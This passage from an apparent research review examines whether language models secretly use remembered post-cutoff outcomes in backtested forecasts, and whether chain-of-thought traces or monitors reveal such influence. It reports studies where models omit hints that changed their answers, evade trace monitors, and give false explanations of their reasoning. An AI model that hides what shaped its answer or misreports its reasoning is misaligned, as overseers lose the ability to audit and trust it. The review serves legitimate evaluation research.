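The seen and unseen questions also differ in how far ahead the model had to forecast. Every forecast had the same as-of date, 1 January 2023. The seen questions resolved within about 15 months of that date, and the unseen ones at least two years after it. Someone in January 2023 would have found it harder to forecast the politics of 2025 than the politics of spring 2023, so even a perfectly obedient model could have a positive gap.

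Li and colleagues used the scores of Metaculus's human forecasters to check whether the unseen questions were harder. In the first two weeks after each question opened, the forecasters scored similarly on the seen questions (0.232) and the unseen ones (0.243). But they had access to the news up to the day of each forecast, so a question about 2025 was no further ahead for them than a question about 2023 had been. Their scores therefore can't show how much harder the later questions were to forecast from January 2023.

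The human scores also support the case for leaks. If the models averaged 0.24 on unseen questions and the gap was nearly 0.08, they scored about 0.16 on seen questions despite the instruction. Human forecasters with up-to-date news scored 0.232 on those questions. A model that used nothing from after January 2023 would have had less information than they did, so it is hard to see how it could have done so much better. The human score is fairly easy to beat, though, because it is barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

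A comparison of two models avoids the problem of distance. Both models were given the same as-of date and the same questions, which resolved in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's training cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions that neither model could have seen, it did worse, scoring 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21, so better forecasting skill alone doesn't explain its lead.

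DeepSeek-V3.2 may have remembered the outcomes or only the news that led up to them, but either would be a leak. This is the best evidence in the paper, although Li and colleagues don't report how many questions it is based on. If the questions were spread evenly over the three years, there would be about 40 in the quarter. One forecast of 0.9 for an event that didn't happen would then add 0.02 to a model's average, so three or four such misses by GPT-5.1 could have produced the whole difference.

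Li and colleagues also plotted the two models' scores by quarter. GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at a January 2025 cutoff. If later questions were just harder, both models should have got worse at the same time. The quarterly scores are probably as noisy as the comparison above. Plotting the other seven models' scores in the same way would show whether the pattern is general.

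#### Inconsistencies in the paper

Several inconsistencies in the paper affect how reliable these checks are. It gives the number of questions as 470 in one place and 477 in others. It lists DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff as December 2024 in the list of models but January 2025 in the checks. If the earlier date is correct, the model might not have seen the outcomes of some late-2024 questions, which would tend to reduce its advantage.

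It is also unclear how the paper classified the late-2024 questions. They resolved after the earliest training cutoff and before the latest, so by the stated rule they belong to neither the seen nor the unseen set, yet those two sets account for all 477 questions. One question that the paper presents as unseen, about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon, resolved in November 2024. If the unseen set includes outcomes that some models had learned, those models would have scored too well on it, and the true gap would be larger than the reported one.

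Finally, the comparison with human forecasters uses a gap of 0.13 for the models. This is larger than any average gap Li and colleagues report for models given the instruction, and the score of 0.11 for seen questions matches their score for models without it. It is fairer to compare the gap of 0.011 for people with the gaps of 0.064 to 0.097 for models given the instruction, which is still a large difference.

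None of these problems would make an obedient model do better on questions it has seen, but they do make the size of the gap uncertain. Leaks may also raise the scores on unseen questions, because a model with a cutoff in late 2024 can use nearly two years of forbidden news to forecast an event in 2025. The gap does not measure that part of the leakage.

### Do reasoning models hide more?

The reasoning models had both the cleanest traces and the largest gaps. This led Li and colleagues to suggest that training rewards these models both for correct answers and for following instructions, so they learn to write compliant reasoning that leads to a memorized answer.

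The evidence for this is thin. The reasoning group contains only GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, so one unusual model could produce the difference. If two of them had the other group's gap of 0.067, a gap of 0.157 for the third would raise the average to 0.097. The grouping is also questionable, because Li and colleagues count gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b as non-reasoning models, although OpenAI trained both to reason before answering. The difference in clean traces, 98.8% against 98.2%, is too small to add much support.

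The models differ in other ways that could affect the gap. For example, a more capable model may remember more outcomes. A better test would run the same model with reasoning on and off, or compare versions from before and after reasoning training.

Gao and colleagues report a similar comparison, which suggests the opposite. DeepSeek built both R1, a reasoning model, and V3 from the same base model. On questions where a later event had changed the answer, R1 succeeded 70% to 72% of the time, depending on the prompt, and V3 only 13% to 15%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 succeeded about half the time, compared with 14% to 20% for GPT-4o.

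The two results can both be right because the studies measured different things. Gao and colleagues gave the models two answers to choose from, and a model that reasons well can work out which one fits the cutoff, perhaps by using its knowledge of what happened later. Li and colleagues asked for a probability, so the models had no such answer to pick out and may have found it harder to remove the influence of what they knew. Reasoning could therefore help a model give the expected answer without making its forecasts depend any less on later knowledge. Experiments with planted hints test more directly whether reasoning models mention what influenced them.

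### The example traces

Li and colleagues illustrate hidden leaks with four forecasts made under the instruction to reason as of 1 January 2023. In the first pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. It gave a probability of 1.00, and Finland did join that April. Its reasoning stated that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the expansion, but neither approved Finland's membership until March 2023. Both statements are explicit leaks, so they are evidence that models sometimes ignore the instruction, but not that a clean trace can hide forbidden knowledge.

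The matching unseen question asked whether any country would sign the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for space exploration, in June 2025. The model reasoned that countries had been signing at about one a month. If signings occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a given month is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. The model answered 67%, and no country signed. Li and colleagues treat this as the model failing when it had no remembered outcome to help it, but even a well-calibrated forecast of 67% should miss about one time in three.

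The second pair concerns ceasefires. The forecast about Israel and Lebanon was supposed to show a model that didn't know the outcome. It gave a probability of 0.45 and cited a report from 25 November 2024 that a deal was close, nearly two years after the as-of date. The model may not have known that the ceasefire followed two days later, but it openly used forbidden news. (The paper attributes this forecast to DeepSeek-R1 in one place and Gemini 2.5 Pro in another.)

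The other question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 1 January 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a probability of 0.04, and there was no ceasefire. This is the only example of a confident, correct forecast on a seen question without an obvious leak in the quoted reasoning. But someone in January 2023 could reasonably have given the same number, because both armies were still fighting and no serious peace talks were under way. Knowing the outcome would also hardly have improved the score, since a forecast of 0.10 would have scored 0.01, compared with 0.0016 for 0.04.

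An auditor might still be suspicious because the model suggested a starting point of 10% to 20%, based on earlier wars, and then settled on 4%. Memory of later events could explain the drop, but so could information available in January 2023 about how that war was going.

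## Does the trace show what the model actually used?

Nobody can tell whether memory lowered Gemini's ceasefire forecast to 4%, because nobody can ask the same model the same question with its memory of 2023 removed. Researchers can make that kind of comparison if they put the information in the prompt instead. They ask a question, ask it again with a planted hint, and keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. Then they count how often the model mentions the hint in its trace. When a model switches without mentioning the hint, its trace probably leaves out something that affected the answer.

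### How often do models mention a hint?

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a suggestion from a supposed expert could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Chen, Benton and colleagues then tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

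Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models from nine families, in four steps:

1. Ask each of 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Count the hint as influential only if the model changed its answer to the hinted one.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Hints written into the prompt changed the answer 10,276 times. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen, Benton and colleagues found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the model may have changed since then, that the new hints were more explicit, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment.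 One of the new hints told the model outright to use the information.

The choice of judge made a large difference. In a second method, Young searched each trace for phrases such as "professor said" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. A panel of three language models judged the traces without a match.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
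|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, whereas the phrase search only looked for a mention. A model can repeat the professor's opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds, which may explain the 43-point difference for that hint. Leak auditors also have to choose between counting mentions and judging dependence when a model mentions a late fact in its trace and then appears to set it aside.

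Young also compared traces with final answers, using a simple keyword search. It found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For gpt-oss-120b, it found them in 93% of the traces and none of the answers. Young calls this suppression, but a model answering a multiple-choice question has little reason to mention the professor in its final answer. Either way, an auditor who reads only the final answers could miss influences that the raw traces reveal.

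### What happens when the model is told to set something aside?

Most hint experiments let the model use the hint, while a backtest forbids the model to use later information. Duzan and Stickland (2026) came closer to a backtest in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*. They gave seven reasoning models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added a passing remark that counted against the option the model normally chose. The remark might be that critics had objected to an airline's labour practices.

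A monitor based on GPT-5 read the traces from cases where the model switched its choice. The monitor was told which remark to look for, but it detected the remark's influence in only 16% of these traces. The researchers then added instructions like those a developer might use to keep a model on topic. One told the model to rely on practical factors such as price and timing, not on background details mentioned in passing. Another told it to open its reasoning with a confident phrase. Detection fell to as low as 5%, but the remarks still changed the models' choices.

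Telling a model to ignore information can therefore make the information's influence harder to see without removing that influence. This may also have happened in the clean traces that Li and colleagues collected under an as-of date. Their auditor's task was also harder than this monitor's, because the auditor had no advance information about which later event might have influenced each forecast.

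The monitor caught more switches when the remark took several steps to work out. In one version, the model had to discover that an airline belonged to a group whose contractor had withheld overtime pay. The monitor caught 51% of those switches, compared with 12% for the corresponding simple remarks. A model that remembers an election result has nothing to work out, so such a leak may be closer to the simple remarks, which were harder to detect.

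*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports a related effect in creative writing. Seven models received a secret word and an instruction not to mention it, but the word still influenced the themes of their stories. When told to hide the word actively, all but one avoided its themes so consistently that the avoidance became a clue. GPT-4o's absurd share-price forecasts, described earlier, may be a similar case of a model avoiding an answer available to it.

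### Did the model decide before it reasoned?

A model may leave a hint out of its trace because it settled on the hinted answer before writing anything and then rationalised it. If this explained every omission, models should stop leaving out influences when a question is too hard to answer without reasoning.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tests this with difficult medical cases. Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions, using details such as the patient's age, sex and laboratory results. The researchers first made the model answer without reasoning, and kept only cases where it gave the correct diagnosis with a probability below 1%. They then let it reason, with and without one of the details, and compared how often it was right.

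If p₁ is the share of correct answers with the detail and p₀ the share without it, then

minimum share influenced = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

If the model is right 50 times out of 100 with the detail and 40 times without it, at least 10 of the 50 correct answers, or 20%, must depend on the detail. This minimum averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a field about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The model almost never presented either detail as a factor in its reasoning. It couldn't have been rationalising a diagnosis it had already reached, because it hardly ever gave that diagnosis when it answered without reasoning.

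The detail might still have affected the answer separately, after the necessary reasoning was finished. To check, Bürger and colleagues added the detail to reasoning written without it, at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence must have passed through the reasoning, even though the model didn't acknowledge it there.

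The experiment can't identify which individual answers the detail influenced. In the example above, nothing distinguishes the 10 extra correct answers from the 40 that the model would have got right anyway. An experiment that showed leaks across a whole backtest would have the same limitation, so an evaluator couldn't use it to decide which forecasts to discard. The models were also fairly small, with at most 31 billion parameters, because the method needs thousands of traces for each case.

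### Many small nudges

A hint can also influence a model gradually, by affecting which facts it recalls and when it reconsiders. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) looked for this by moving parts of a trace into a prompt that didn't contain the hint.

The researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions in which a professor recommended a wrong answer. The model answered each question 100 times with this hint and 100 times without it. On 40 questions, the hint raised the rate of the wrong answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each of these, the researchers chose one trace in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the professor. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of the trace, and had it finish the reasoning 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences,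 the first three, and so on.

The model chose the hinted answer more often as it received more of the trace. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The model could no longer see the hint, but the reasoning the hint had influenced was plausible enough that the model didn't immediately reject it.

Part of that rise would probably occur with any trace that ended in the wrong answer, even if no hint had influenced it. A stronger test would compare these traces with ones that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. Macar and colleagues also found that the word "Wait", which often marks the point where a model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. This result doesn't have the same weakness, because it comes from comparing hinted with unhinted traces.

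A similar pattern appeared in hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B assessed identical CVs under names that suggested different ethnicities and genders. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such decisions, but the candidate's name affected which arguments appeared in the reasoning, and these arguments affected the decision. A common argument against an interview, for example, was that the candidate was overqualified.

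If remembered outcomes work the same way, they could skew a model's choice of precedents, as in the earlier example of Truman and Johnson. An auditor might notice across many forecasts that the precedents favour the actual outcome too often, but could rarely prove a leak from a single forecast.

### Is an incomplete trace misleading?

A trace can omit a hint and still describe much of the reasoning accurately. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint experiments treat incomplete explanations as false ones. Some omissions are inevitable because a model can't fit every influence on its answer into a few paragraphs.

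Researchers planted hints in questions for three small models. When a model switched its answer after a hint was added, its trace didn't mention the hint at least 80% of the time. The researchers then replaced each of these traces with an ellipsis. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many tests, and 60% in one. The written reasoning had affected those answers, even though it left out the hint.

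They also generated 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* responses giving the hinted answer would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's recommendation, the chance for Google's gemma-3-4b was close to 90% with 16 responses. It stayed below 50% for the other two small models. Extra responses made little difference for hints in attached data or marked with black squares.

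Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that the hint influenced the reasoning even when the model didn't mention it. But the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of responses anyway. If a model mentioned the hint in a random 13% of its traces, there would be an 89% chance of at least one mention in 16 traces (1 − 0.87¹⁶). If it mentioned the hint in only 0.1% of traces, that chance would be 1.6%, so the results would look almost flat. Different mention rates could therefore explain both results. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that this measure can't settle the question for an individual case.

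Their better evidence comes from combining prompts and traces. They compared three probabilities of the hinted answer:

- *a*: the prompt has no hint, and the model wrote the trace without one.
- *b*: the prompt has no hint, but the model wrote the trace with one.
- *c*: the prompt has a hint, but the model wrote the trace without one.

The difference *b* − *a* measures the hint's effect through the trace, and *c* − *a* measures its direct effect. With the professor's recommendation, all three small models showed an effect through the trace on every set of questions, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. With the hint in attached data, which gave the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits rationalisation better. Remembering an election result is closer to the hint in attached data, while a vague memory of how a campaign went may be more like the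 professor's recommendation.

The 80% figure is less certain because the judge was weak. Measured against the researchers' own labels, it found only 31% of the traces that mentioned a hint, and only 36% of the traces it flagged actually mentioned one. These errors partly cancel in the total, but the labels on individual traces are unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the ellipsis test on traces that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusion held.

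All this evidence is compatible with a mixture of rationalised answers and gradual nudges. Omission is not necessarily deliberate, since *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that models have limited control over what their traces contain. An incomplete trace is still useful to an auditor because any leak it contains may have affected the forecast, but it would be a mistake to treat the trace as a full list of influences.

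### Can the auditor just ask?

An auditor could ask the model afterwards whether it used something it was supposed to ignore. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of question in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by inserting a sentence into a model's reasoning and asking the model about the sentence's effect.

In one test, researchers asked a model for the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Without interference, Albert Einstein appeared in over 99% of the lists. The researchers then added a sentence to the model's reasoning, written as if the model had thought of it, that gave a reason to leave Einstein out. The reason was either absurd (the model hates humans and Einstein was one) or more plausible (political propagandists had misused his name). The model then continued from that sentence and gave its list, and the researchers asked it why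 Einstein was missing.

They did this with 50 questions, each of which had one item that models almost always included:

| Model | Item still listed, absurd reason | Reason disclosed | Item still listed, plausible reason | Reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

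The inserted text clearly affected the answers, which is a good reason to take explicit leaks in a trace seriously. But the models rarely disclosed the absurd reason and instead offered others, such as wanting a more diverse list.

The disclosure rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing, but elsewhere that they asked it in all 30,000 cases. If the rates cover every case, DeepSeek-R1 could have disclosed the plausible reason in up to 63% of the lists that omitted the item (35.3 / 56.4).

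Hao and colleagues regard the false explanations as concealment, and they found internal activity associated with deception and flattery when models gave these explanations. Part of the result may be simpler to explain, because developers train models not to express hatred of humans. A model is therefore unlikely to repeat that reason, even if it is not trying to conceal anything. Models disclosed the plausible reasons more often, as this explanation would predict.

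Whatever the cause, a model's denial that it used a remembered outcome is weak evidence. At least one model in this experiment could still read the inserted sentence, since it described it in its reply. If a memory influenced a forecast without appearing in the trace, the model would have no such text to consult. An admission is also hard to interpret. A model that says it remembered who won the election has shown that it knows the result, but it may have recalled the result only when the auditor asked.

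### When a fact appears only in the trace

Auditors can also read too much into what a trace does contain. This can happen with *unlearning*, where developers train a model to stop producing particular information. If the information disappears from the model's answers but still appears in its traces, auditors may conclude that the model has kept a hidden copy.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined this inference in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*. They taught a 7-billion-parameter model about 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive phrase in their biography. The training also taught the model to restate the biography in its reasoning. They then trained the model to forget the phrases, but applied this training only to its answers.

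The researchers gave the model the first six tokens of each phrase and checked whether the whole phrase appeared. It appeared in 60% of the answers and 83% of the traces, a 23-point gap that could suggest hidden knowledge. But when they replaced the trace with a short text that didn't contain the phrase, without changing the model, the phrase appeared in only 37% of the answers. With an empty trace, it appeared in 20%. In a second training run, the phrase appeared in 98% to 100% of the answers after the same replacements.

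The result depended heavily on the text that came before the answer, so the gap can't measure how much the model still stores. Li, Fan and Zhuang conclude that the gap neither proves nor rules out hidden memorisation. Their experiment does less to weaken the simpler inference that a model which completes an invented phrase must have learned it somewhere, because the prompt contained only the beginning of each phrase and the researchers had designed the phrases to be unlikely to occur elsewhere.

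In a backtest, a fact in the trace from after the cutoff date can have several sources. Before concluding that the model remembered it from training, the auditor should check whether it appeared in the prompt or any search results, and rule out that the model made it up, as may have happened in *Hargress*.

A software error can also hide leaks. On a second model, the same test found the phrase in 100% of the answers but only 8% of the traces. The marker that ends the reasoning was missing from at least 60% of the responses, and the program treated those traces as empty. An auditor who separates traces from answers automatically should count the empty traces before reporting that the traces contain no leaks.

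### Do these results apply to remembered outcomes?

The most important result still applies to forecasting, wherever the influence came from. Models can omit something that affected their answer, even when they needed to reason to reach that answer, so a trace that doesn't mention leaked information can't establish that the forecast didn't use any. The reasoning in the medical experiment is the closest to forecasting, because the model had to weigh several pieces of evidence instead of copying a suggested answer.

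The percentages from the hint experiments don't carry over to backtests, because they don't come from remembered outcomes. Suppose that 1.6% of the traces in a backtest state a leak, and that every stated leak affected the forecast. If models acknowledge 70% of the leaks that affect their forecasts, about 2.3% of the forecasts used a leak, but if they acknowledge 5%, 32% did. Both acknowledgment rates are close to results from the hint experiments.

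A hint is easier for a model to identify than a memory. It appears in a particular sentence of the prompt, and the model can refer to it as "the professor's suggestion". A memory of later events may have no clear source or date, and the model may not distinguish it from ordinary background knowledge when it writes, which would make the trace less likely to mention it. But a remembered outcome often comes with names, dates and consequences that can appear in the trace, while a hint may contain only a single letter.

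Most of the planted hints also pointed to wrong answers, whereas a remembered outcome is usually right. A model may mention a wrong hint because the hint conflicts with its reasoning, and a correct memory creates no such conflict. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds for memory, acknowledgement rates from wrong hints overstate how often a model in a backtest would acknowledge a remembered outcome.

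The experimental method is the hardest part to transfer because researchers can't remove a memory the way they can remove a hint. They need other evidence that the model knew the outcome and that this knowledge changed its forecast.

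## Which tests detect remembered outcomes that the trace does not show?

The easiest test is to compare how well a model forecasts events from before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier events, memory is the obvious explanation. Li and colleagues relied mainly on this comparison, which doesn't require reading any traces.

Zhang and Stadie showed in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) that models can fail this check without remembering any outcome. They tested five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. For each model, they split the questions at the middle resolution date and compared the model's Brier score on each half with that of crowd forecasts from prediction markets and forecasting websites. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did better relative to the crowd on the earlier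 half than on the later one, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor who took the middle date for the training cutoff would have concluded that all four remembered outcomes.

Zhang and Stadie's explanation is *recency*: a model has more information about times close to its cutoff. If its training data end in December, they include polls for an election the next month, but they will be a year old by the January after that.

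The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had no significant gap, probably because its questions covered only March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie restricted the questions for all five models to those months, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017. This fits that explanation, although the 95% intervals allow gaps of 0.04 to 0.06.

### Why more questions do not help

For questions from before the cutoff,

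observed error = honest error − error saved by leaks,

where the honest error is the average Brier score that the model would get from legitimate information alone. An evaluator sees only the observed error. If it is 0.11, the honest error might also be 0.11, with no leaks, or it might be 0.20, with leaks saving 0.09.

Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't show which is true. They assume only that leaks don't make the average score worse and that outcomes after the cutoff can't leak. Under these assumptions, leaks could have reduced the error by as little as 0 or as much as 1 minus the observed error, because the worst possible Brier score is 1. Statisticians call such a quantity *not identified*.

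Asking more questions would give a more precise estimate of the observed error, 0.11, but wouldn't show how much the leaks lowered it. Even if the evaluator assumes that an honest forecaster's error is at most 0.25, the error from always answering 0.5, the leaks could have lowered the error by anything from 0 to 0.14. That range is wide compared with the differences between good forecasters, which are often less than 0.01.

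Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff doesn't settle whether it remembered outcomes. The later scores show its error without leaks, but that error can be different before the cutoff, where the questions are less recent. So equal scores don't prove that a backtest is clean, because the earlier questions may have been harder and leaks may have made up the difference.

The evaluator therefore needs information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie propose two sources, a known cutoff date and a second model that can't have seen the outcomes.

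### A jump at the cutoff

If a model forecasts without using remembered outcomes, its error should change gradually with the date of the event, because its knowledge goes out of date gradually. Remembered outcomes should stop abruptly at the training cutoff, because the training data can't contain results that hadn't happened yet. A sudden rise in error at the cutoff is therefore a sign that the model used remembered outcomes on earlier questions. Economists call this method *regression discontinuity*.

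The evaluator takes three steps:

1. Sort the questions by how long before or after the cutoff they resolved.
2. Estimate the average error just before the cutoff and just after it.
3. Subtract the first from the second.

If the error is 0.15 just before the cutoff and 0.20 just after, leaks saved about 0.05 per question near that date.

This test works only if the evaluator has the right cutoff date and nothing else changes on that date. A benchmark that switched to harder questions in the same month would produce a jump even without any leaks.

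A small jump also doesn't rule out large leaks from older outcomes. Outcomes from the last weeks before the cutoff had little time to reach the training data, so a model may remember them less well than older ones. Some outcomes just after the cutoff are practically settled before it, such as an election with lopsided polls, so the model does well on those too. Both effects shrink the jump.

To correct a whole backtest, the evaluator must assume how honest error changes over time and project it backwards. Zhang and Stadie tried this with GPT-4o's success rate on programming problems. The correction ranged from −0.105 to +0.172 depending on the curve and the period they used, so they reported only the jump.

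### A model that cannot know the outcomes

The second method compares how much two models' errors change between the same two sets of questions. The control model must have a training cutoff before any of the questions resolved. Economists call this *difference-in-differences*, and an example with invented numbers shows how it works:

| | Error before the tested model's cutoff | Error after it | Change |
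|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Control model | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The control can't remember any of the outcomes, so its change of 0.02 must come from the questions or from recency. If these changed the tested model's error by the same amount, leaks account for the other 0.04. Without leaks, its error before the cutoff would then have been 0.18 instead of 0.14.

The control can be a worse forecaster overall, as long as its error changes by as much as the tested model's would without leaks. A very weak control makes little use of recent knowledge, so its error may hardly change, and the method then counts the tested model's gains from recent knowledge as leaks. If the control's error changes too much, the method can miss leaks.

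An evaluator can check whether the errors of the tested model and the control move together on later questions, whose outcomes neither model could know, but not on earlier ones, where leaks may already have changed the tested model's error. The control's older cutoff makes this problem worse, because its knowledge is out of date for the whole period, while the tested model's is current for part of it.

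### Testing the method on planted leaks

Zhang and Stadie checked these methods against a known answer by training two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B on the same text, mixed with invented news reports about forecasting questions. One copy's reports included the outcomes, while the other copy was trained on the same reports with the outcomes removed. The questions had resolved before April 2026, which served as an artificial cutoff.

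The number of reports per question varied at random from 0 to 64. Reading the outcomes didn't help on questions with no reports. It improved the average Brier score by about 0.01 with one report, 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64.

At the artificial cutoff, error jumped by 0.052 for the copy that had read the outcomes and by 0.012 for the one that had not. A false cutoff 120 days earlier produced no significant jump. The method therefore detected the leak and dated it correctly.

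However, it overestimated the saving, which actually averaged 0.024 per question, less than half the jump. In the planted reports, 83% of the outcomes were "No", and the copy that read them shifted towards "No" on every question. This added little to its error before the cutoff, where fewer than one in five outcomes were "Yes", but more afterwards, where over a third were. Part of the rise in its error after the cutoff therefore came from this shift.

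The simple before-and-after comparison would also have found the planted leak. It gave a gap of 0.053 for the copy that had read the outcomes and 0.001 for the other. The experiment therefore shows that the jump method can find a planted leak, but not that it finds leaks that the simple comparison misses.

### Results on leading models

The jump method also worked on programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench, where other evidence had already suggested leaks. Relative to models with later cutoffs, GPT-4o's solve rate was 9.0 percentage points higher on problems from just before its October 2023 cutoff than on problems from just after it. The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at the other five dates tested.

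Results for newer models were less clear. The estimate for GPT-5 was −11.9 points, which would mean that memory hurt its performance. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the comparison models had improved on later problems in a way that GPT-5 hadn't, which violates the method's main assumption.

They then tested forecasts from eight models for leaks. The table gives the estimated improvement in Brier score and the smallest improvement that each test would detect 80% of the time.

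| Method | Model | Estimated improvement | Smallest reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at the model's own cutoff | DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| | Kimi-K2.6 | 0.022 | 0.111 |
| | GPT-5.4 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.034 | 0.053 |
| Change compared with GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| | Kimi-K2.6 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| | GLM-4.7 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
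| | MiniMax-M3 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

None of the estimates is significantly above zero. Those for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are significantly below zero, perhaps because using GPT-5 as the control overcorrects. When Zhang and Stadie used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control, the estimate for Qwen rose from 0.020 to 0.055, as they would expect with a weak control.

These results don't rule out that the models used remembered outcomes. A model that gained 0.04 from memory would probably pass either test, and a gain of that size is enough to change a ranking of good forecasters. The comparison for Qwen also used July 2025 as the boundary, which may fall well inside its training period. If Qwen remembered outcomes equally well on both sides of that date, the gains from memory would cancel out in the comparison.

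Another comparison did find a leak in GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-Mini submitted before the questions resolved, so those forecasts can't contain remembered outcomes. GPT-5.5's error relative to those forecasts jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval of 0.057 to 0.124.

The earlier test may have missed this because its comparison models, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, had January 2026 cutoffs and could remember many of the same outcomes. But the new estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and the same comparison gave a significant jump of 0.030 at April 2026, which is not a cutoff date for GPT-5.5. Other false cutoff dates gave jumps of up to 0.048, well below 0.078. Zhang and Stadie call the result a sign of contamination, not an accusation.

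The paper describes a prompt that gave the question, its rules and its resolution date, and asked for a probability. It mentions no instruction to ignore later knowledge, and reasoning was turned off where possible. The results therefore show how much memory affects a model that hasn't been told to ignore it, and a model given that instruction might gain less from memory.

### How much can a faint memory improve a score?

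A model doesn't have to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie describe a partial memory as pulling the forecast some fraction *w* of the way from its honest value to the truth:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome.

The distance left between the forecast and the outcome is 1 − w times the original distance. The Brier score squares that distance, so the remaining error is (1 − w)² times the honest error. The error saved is therefore

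honest error × [1 − (1 − w)²] = honest error × w(2 − w).

Suppose the honest forecast is 0.4 and the event happens, so that the honest error is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36:

| Pull towards the truth (w) | Forecast | Error | Error saved | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.360 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.292 | 0.068 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.176 | 0.184 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.270 | 75% |
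| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.360 | 100% |

A pull of 0.3 gives about half the benefit of knowing the answer but moves the forecast only from 0.40 to 0.58. A model can make that move while citing only facts from before the as-of date. For example, it might start from a base rate of 50% instead of 40% and then give slightly more weight to a favourable poll. An informed person could have made both choices at the time. An auditor would see the forecast of 0.58 but not the 0.40 that the model would have given without remembering the outcome.

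Memory helps most when the outcome was surprising. If the honest forecast had been 0.9, even perfect recall could save only 0.01.

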